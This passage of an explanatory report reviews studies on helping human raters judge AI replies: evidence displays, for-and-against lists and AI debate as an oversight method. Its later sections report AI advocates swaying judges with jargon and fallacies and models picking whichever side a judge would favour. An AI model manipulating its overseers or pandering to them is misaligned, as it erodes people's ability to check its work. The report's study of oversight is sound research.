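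The evidence consisted of scores for features such as the house's age. For a feature *x* and a price range *h*,

weight of evidence = log [ *P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*) ]

The score is positive if the feature is more common among houses in that range than among the others, and negative if it is less common.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right |
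|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three ranges, no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction accounted for nearly all of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Adding evidence about the other options led people to reject far fewer of the model's right answers. The group that saw this evidence also gave the most accurate probabilities of the three groups and took no longer than the others.

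Compared with showing the usual prediction and evidence, the third design reduced agreement with the model by about 7 points when the model was right and about 21 points when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, the design helps overall only if the model is wrong at least 24% of the time. The true threshold is probably higher, because someone who avoids the model's wrong price range can still pick the other wrong one.

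The evidence itself could mislead participants. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and all the participants who explained their choices accepted it. A list of moral considerations could mislead raters in the same way, and it isn't constrained by a formula as the house evidence was. A developer could calculate how often replies that break a promise received low ratings in the past, but the rater would learn only what earlier raters thought about promises.

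### Arguments for both answers before a chat

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of AI-written arguments on both sides. In its first study, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI, an early ChatGPT model, was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

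Participants first gave an answer and a probability that it was right. Half of them then read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. Next, all participants chatted with the AI and could ask it anything, including which answer was right. Finally, they revised their answers and probabilities. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

| | No arguments first | Arguments for both answers first |
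|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the AI's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

A log-odds shift of 1.60 would take someone from 50% to about 83% confidence in the AI's answer, and a shift of 1.07 would take them to about 74%. Reading both arguments therefore made people less willing to follow the AI, even though they could still ask for its verdict.

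It also made them more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and it rests on one question per person, or about 96 answers in each group. They found no matching loss where the AI was right, whereas the fact-checking experiments did. If there was no loss, the 4-point difference in overall accuracy would mean a gain of about 16 points on the questions the AI got wrong. But the overall improvement could be due to chance, and neither group beat the AI's accuracy of 75%.

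The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. The group that saw both arguments did worse on it because its members were less confident in an AI that was usually right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, someone who always gives its answer a probability of 80% has an expected score of 0.19, while someone who always says 55% has an expected score of 0.23. Less confidence can therefore look like worse calibration even if the person copies fewer mistakes. Recchia and colleagues note that the result may not hold with a less accurate AI.

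The chat also makes the results harder to interpret. Participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from the AI in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the AI switched to the right answer during the chat and stuck to it. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several of its responses, or both. A rater who reads a fixed list can't question the AI in this way, and a newer model might contradict itself less.

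In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which had no chat, showing explanations for both answers had a clearer trade-off. Compared with seeing only ChatGPT's explanation for its own verdict, people did better when ChatGPT was wrong and worse when it was right. By the break-even formula, showing both sides would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time. In the DeepMind study, two-sided fact-checks made no clear difference whether the AI was right or wrong.

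### Research that strengthened a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues' second study suggests why opposing considerations should appear early. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics. For each question, participants recorded an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also got a list of AI-written questions to look into.

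People in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was true even of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The list of questions didn't improve accuracy (73% with it, 74% without), perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of the questions would guide a non-expert well.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have found support for some of GPT-4's individual claims and taken it as support for its conclusion. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also got 73% right. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all 106.

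No group in the second study saw arguments for both answers, so we don't know whether seeing both would have prevented the problem. But the result is a reason to doubt that raters who read a one-sided critique will correct for it by checking further. If a rater believes that the loan reply leaves the mother uninformed, she may reread it, notice the Friday deadline, and take the delay as further proof.

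### Whether reasons change moral judgments

People who have already made a choice in a moral dilemma are hard to persuade. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a dilemma, then evaluated reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Most kept their choice whichever reasons they saw. Those who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds slightly more often than those who saw only supporting ones. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favorably.

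*MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset of moral ratings of actions shown in images and text, reports a similar result from actual labeling work. When a model's rating differed from an annotator's by at least one point out of five, the software prompted the annotator to reconfirm their rating. Annotators changed their rating in only 6.9% of these 5,284 cases.

These results differ greatly from those of the experiment in Japan, where about a third of people switched sides. Tamura and colleagues gave them only a counterargument, with no reasons supporting their own side. The dilemmas and the participants also differed, so we can't say how much of the difference in results comes from showing both sides. If showing both sides does matter, a for-and-against list shown after a first rating will mostly leave that rating unchanged, whether the objections are good or bad.

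Miller cites a study of anesthesiology residents that seems to favor forming a view first. Residents who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best residents quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. But a doctor can learn from a patient's condition that her diagnosis is wrong, while a moral rater who discounts the points against her rating of 6 may never meet anything that forces her to reconsider.

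The kind of consideration may also matter. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* found that people revise moral judgments when they learn new facts about the context. A consideration that points out something the rater missed, such as the promise, may therefore affect her rating more than a reminder that honesty is important, which she already knew.

People also seem more open to the other side when their intuitions are weaker. Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, asked some people to reason for their own view of a trolley dilemma, against it, or both. Reasoning against their own view changed judgments in the switch dilemma but had little effect in the footbridge dilemma, which provokes stronger intuitions. Reasoning only for their own view had no effect, and neither did just waiting two minutes.

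### Telling strong arguments from weak ones

A for-and-against design relies on raters to give more weight to better arguments. In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this with a story about consensual incest between adult siblings. They reported that a strong argument defending the behavior persuaded people more than a weak one, but only if people had time to reflect. This suggested that a rating screen could improve judgments by showing raters two arguments and giving them time to think.

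*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger studies of Czech students that failed to reproduce the earlier result. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of reflection made a difference. In the second, with 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which didn't depend on time to reflect. The story was about incest, which most people react to firmly, so their judgments may have been unusually hard to change by argument. Few people react firmly to a chatbot's advice about a loan. Still, these studies give no reason to expect that a pause will help raters sort good moral arguments from bad ones.

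Thinking about reasons may also shift ratings. Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that people became more sensitive to moral norms when they thought about reasons for their choices (*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*). A rater who considers reasons for and against in the loan case might therefore give more weight to the rule that people should keep promises, even if the two lists are balanced. Comparing ratings from the for-and-against screen with ratings from a screen that has no AI text would reveal such a shift, though it wouldn't show which ratings are better.

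### How a balanced list can mislead

The AI may argue better for one side. When people in Si and colleagues' experiment saw explanations for both answers, they most often decided by choosing the more convincing one (41.8% of the time). If the AI writes a vivid sentence about a mother losing her savings and a dull one about confidentiality, it has recommended a low rating without giving a number. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) lists one-sidedness among the faults in language models' reasoning about dilemmas. A model with this fault gives only the merits of the option it chose. Asking for both sides prevents the most obvious form of this, but the model can still include only a token point for the side it disfavors.

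Some of the models' biases are predictable. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people on realistic dilemmas and found that the models favored doing nothing more often. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

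The models were also biased toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) traces both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because a version of Llama without that training didn't show them. The researchers tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so current ones may differ. They didn't test whether the biased advice influences people.

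The loan reply tells the user to act if her brother doesn't. A model biased toward inaction might list three good reasons for staying out of it and only one for telling her mother, even if the interface hides its verdict.

Order can add to the problem, since people in Xu and colleagues' experiment favored whichever AI suggestion came first. Models have a similar weakness. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices.

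The opposite failure is false balance, in which two equal columns make a clear case look disputed. If a reply helps a user secretly empty her mother's bank account, an AI told to give three points for each side will still find three in the reply's favor, perhaps that it is well organized, answers the question and respects the user's autonomy. A rater who would have given the reply a 1 may now give it a 3. People in Si and colleagues' study lost accuracy where ChatGPT was right, perhaps partly because many of those claims had a clear answer that the case for the other side made less obvious.

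Requiring the AI to list equally many points for and against makes clear cases look closer than they are. A designer could let the AI list fewer points on one side, but raters who see one weak point beside four strong ones can tell which side the AI favors, which restores some of the influence the design was supposed to remove. The designer could limit both problems by showing the lists only for items on which two people's independent ratings differ by at least two points. This would exclude most clear cases, but it would also miss items on which both people overlooked the same fact.

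### Checks before the lists reach raters

Equal length is the easiest property to enforce. The software can require each point to be one sentence of 10 to 20 words, and reject a pair of lists whose total word counts differ by more than a tenth. This prevents one side from being more persuasive just because it is longer, but one side's points can still be better than the other's.

The software can counter order effects by randomly choosing which side each rater sees first and storing the choice. If the loan reply averages 5.0 when the favorable points come first and 4.6 when the objections do, the order changes the average by 0.4 points. Randomizing keeps this effect from biasing the overall average, but each rating still depends partly on which side the rater happened to see first.

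A developer can counter the bias toward inaction by asking the AI for considerations twice, once about whether the user should tell her mother and once about whether she should keep quiet. If a reason for telling her appears in only one list, the wording of the question has affected the answer. Combining the two lists and removing duplicates should give a fuller set. Swapping the labels and the order of the options in the prompt would test for the weakness that Oh and Demberg found.

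Humans need to judge the quality of the points. A separate panel can rate the strength of the points one at a time, without knowing the AI's verdict or which points will appear together. The panel's makeup matters because people favor reasons on their own side, as Stanley and colleagues found. Suppose panelists give a strength rating of 6 to points they agree with and 3 to the rest. If 70% of them like the loan reply, the favorable points will average 5.1 and the objections 3.9, even though the two sides are equally well argued. Averaging the ratings of the reply's supporters and critics separately, then weighting the two groups equally, brings both figures to 4.5.

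One side of a question can have better reasons, so it is fairer to test whether the AI states each side as well as that side's supporters would than whether it makes both sides equally strong. The developer could ask people who gave the reply a 6 and people who gave it a 3 to each write their best reason, then mix these reasons with the AI's points before the panel rates them. If the AI's objections score as high as the human ones but its favorable points score much lower, it has understated the case for the reply.

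The developer can detect false balance by including some items on which an independent panel agrees almost unanimously and showing the lists to only half of the raters. If the reply about the bank account averages 1.3 without the lists and 2.4 with them, the lists have made a clear case look doubtful. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* found that moral ratings also change from one sitting to the next without any new reasons, so comparing the two groups is more reliable than asking the same people to rate the reply before and after seeing the lists.

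## Debate between two AI advocates

In a for-and-against design, one AI lists the arguments for both sides, so it has no incentive to look for mistakes in either list. In a debate, each side has its own AI advocate, which tries to win partly by exposing the other's errors. Researchers have tested debate with human judges on short stories, COVID-19 claims, obscure technologies and detective puzzles, but none of those judges made moral ratings. In the main experiment on moral questions, the judge was another AI, so any benefit for moral raters is an inference.

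### How a debate runs

For the loan reply, the software assigns one copy of a model to argue for a rating of 6 and another copy to argue for a 2. Each advocate writes an opening argument, reads its opponent's, and writes a rebuttal. The debate usually lasts two or three rounds, with a word limit. The rater reads the transcript and enters her own rating. In some versions, she can also question the advocates between rounds.

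Suppose the advocate for a 2 falsely claims that the chatbot never told the user to speak up after Friday. The opposing advocate can win the point by quoting the sentence where it did. With a for-and-against list, the rater would have to notice the error herself. If the advocate for a 6 leaves out the user's promise to her brother, the other advocate has a reason to bring it up. This protection is incomplete because two copies of the same model may overlook the same thing.

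### Why truth might have the advantage

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AIs each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an AI trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

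"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination. If both advocates choose their strongest arguments, the judge can decide from one short exchange without seeing the huge number of other possible ones.

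Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with a simple program, *H*. In a two-turn debate about a claim *q*, the advocate for *q* wins if

there is an argument *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = true

Further turns let the same judge settle harder problems. Suppose *H* must run in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With enough turns and perfect play, *H* can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the one *H* can settle alone.

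The proof assumes a judge that never misapplies its own rules, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. They worry that people may accept whatever fits their existing beliefs, and they concede that it is easy to doubt whether debate would work for complex moral questions.

### Short debates that did not help

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw short excerpts chosen to support each of two answers, and some saw the story, the excerpts and a human-written argument for each answer. The excerpts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

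Those arguments didn't respond to each other, so the team added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, picked for doing well in a pilot, now had up to five minutes per judgment. They answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% when they saw only excerpts. The difference could be due to chance, but the study found no sign that rebuttals helped.

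### Stories the judge could not read

Debate did better when the judges had no access to the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both advocates and judges. The advocates had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotes that the software marked as genuine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar setup with AI advocates. Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

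| Judges' accuracy | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Debate had no benefit with GPT-4 in 2023, partly because GPT-4 defended wrong answers badly and so was a fairly harmless consultant. Khan and colleagues had their model write 16 versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. In their tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference.

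These gains may not carry over to moral rating. A judge who can't see the story learns about it from the advocates' quotes, but a moral rater can read the whole reply herself. She is more like the people in the 2022 experiments, who could look at the story and gained nothing from the arguments. Debate might still help if she reads carelessly, since a rebuttal could direct her to a sentence she skipped.

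### An adviser that is wrong half the time

Consultancy is an easy design to beat because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose it as a worst case, to imitate an AI that has learned to sound truthful without being so. But a developer would switch off a critic that was wrong half the time.

The results depend heavily on this choice. In the experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right, compared with 84% for debate. By the break-even formula, debate would beat a human consultant only if the consultant were wrong more than about 14% of the time.

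Recchia and colleagues describe a harder comparison for debate called double consultancy, in which the judge gets a case for each answer but the two advisers don't respond to each other. It was the strongest alternative to debate in the project that introduced it. It is also the better comparison for a developer choosing between a debate and a for-and-against list, because debate differs from it mainly by including rebuttals.

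### Debates about COVID-19 claims

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The claims came from a set of 121 that fact-checkers had already labeled using scientific papers.

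Each participant first answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then took part in three rounds of either debate or consultancy, with GPT-4o as both debaters or as the consultant. In both formats, GPT-4o had sources to cite and the participant could ask questions. Afterward, the participant answered again, gave a new confidence score, and wrote a justification. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

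| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream participants | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical participants | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped mainstream participants and skeptics by about 7 points each. It beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream participants and by 5 among skeptics, but the 5-point lead and the difference between the groups could both be due to chance. Since the gains from debate were almost equal, prior beliefs seem to have affected how people responded to a single adviser more than how they responded to debate.

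When participants' first answer was correct, they switched to a wrong one 51% of the time if a consultant argued against it, but only about 15% of the time after a debate, where an advocate also argued against the correct answer. But participants also corrected wrong first answers less often after a debate, about 45% of the time, compared with 75% when a consultant argued for the right answer.

Participants' ability to tell good reasons for switching from bad ones, measured by *d′* from signal detection theory, was about 0.65 with a consultant who disagreed with them and 0.90 with a debate, but that difference could be due to chance. The debate more clearly increased participants' reluctance to switch at all. Rate-first designs have a similar effect, and this experiment already included one.

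A more accurate consultant would have outperformed debate here too. Participants were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong, so debate's 70% accuracy is better only if the consultant is wrong more than about 30% of the time. People might also trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would make its remaining errors more damaging.

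### Newer debaters and rhetorical tricks

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims concerned ten little-known technologies, and about half the participants started with a false belief about theirs. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

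The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The other groups started at 50% to 52%, so the debate group's low starting point was partly chance. Some of its members might also have corrected themselves on a second try even without the debate. In two other groups that read debates, accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither increase was significant. Discussing the debate with other people afterward brought no further gain.

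A developer also cannot safely replace the human judges with cheaper AI ones. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favorable results for AI judges given a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it.

The way an AI advocate argues can also sway people's verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could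 identify which side had been rewritten.

The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But the opponent could respond in every debate, and this did not cancel the effect of the tricks. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. For moral raters, the nearest equivalent to physical evidence is the text of the reply they are rating, but it can settle only part of the disagreement.

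### When neither side can refute the other

In the loan case, a debate could quickly expose the false claim about Friday and bring up the promise. The advocates might then agree on every fact but still disagree about the rating, because one gives more weight to the promise and the other to the mother's savings. Neither would be lying, so even if lies are hard to defend, that would no longer favor either side.

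The original rules could even mislead the rater here. Irving and colleagues want judges to decide a debate against an advocate if any one of its arguments is flawed, because this keeps debates short. But a moral rating usually combines several considerations. If the rater rejects a rating of 2 because its advocate was wrong about Friday, she may also dismiss that advocate's valid objection about the promise. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, and suggest that advocates state how confident they are in each point.

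Where no argument can be refuted, the more skillful advocate may win. Khan and colleagues measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. An advocate with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Suppose raters would split evenly between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" on their own. If the advocate for "unacceptable" is 100 points stronger and the formula holds for moral questions, 64% of raters will choose "unacceptable".

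A debate may favor one side even when the same model argues both. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*). They first asked each model for its own view several times, and found that models won more often when they argued for the side they had favored. If human raters respond as the judge did, a debate would tilt ratings toward the model's moral views even though both sides get equal space.

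However, the judge was another language model and may have shared the debaters' views. This explanation has some support, because when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as better written. An experiment with human judges could separate the two explanations.

Speaking order can also decide an evenly matched debate. When the advocates took turns, the AI judge in that study favored the one who spoke second, whose last argument went unanswered. People in the detective experiment seemed to lean the other way: they were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the ones in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Having both advocates write at the same time and showing their arguments in random order would guard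 against either bias.

Two other projects studied debates among AI models on everyday moral dilemmas. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had AI agents with different personas argue over who was in the wrong in 131 relationship dilemmas on which human annotators strongly disagreed. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the format of a debate affects the resulting moral judgments. Both projects concern the models' judgments, so they can't show whether a human rater would overrely less on a debate than on a single critique.

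### Time, distrust and weak positions

Debates take a long time to read. In the pilot for the two-turn experiment, good judges took a median of 73 seconds to read the arguments and answer, and another 56 seconds once they had the rebuttals. At that pace, 300 replies would take almost 11 hours. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment took 11 minutes each, and at that pace 300 replies would take 55 hours. Dropping the rater's questions would save some of that time, apparently without reducing accuracy.

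Some raters will ignore both advocates. A quarter of the workers surveyed after the single-turn experiment said they mistrusted the arguments, and raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study may have ignored their one-round debate too. A rater who skips the transcript can't overrely on it, but the developer then gets an unaided rating despite running a debate.

Assigning positions to the advocates can create the same false balance as a for-and-against list, because even the reply about the bank account gets an advocate for a 6, who has as many words as the opposing advocate. On a seven-point scale, a debate between a 6 and a 2 also leaves no one arguing for a 4.

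In the original proposal, both AIs choose their own answers and may choose the same one. But when Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described the judge to them, the models tended to pick the side the judge would like rather than the one they had favored themselves. A developer who lets advocates choose should therefore tell them nothing about the rater. The software could then skip the debate when the advocates pick similar ratings, which would save time on clear cases. However, two copies of a model may also agree because they have made the same mistake, and the rater would then see no argument against it.
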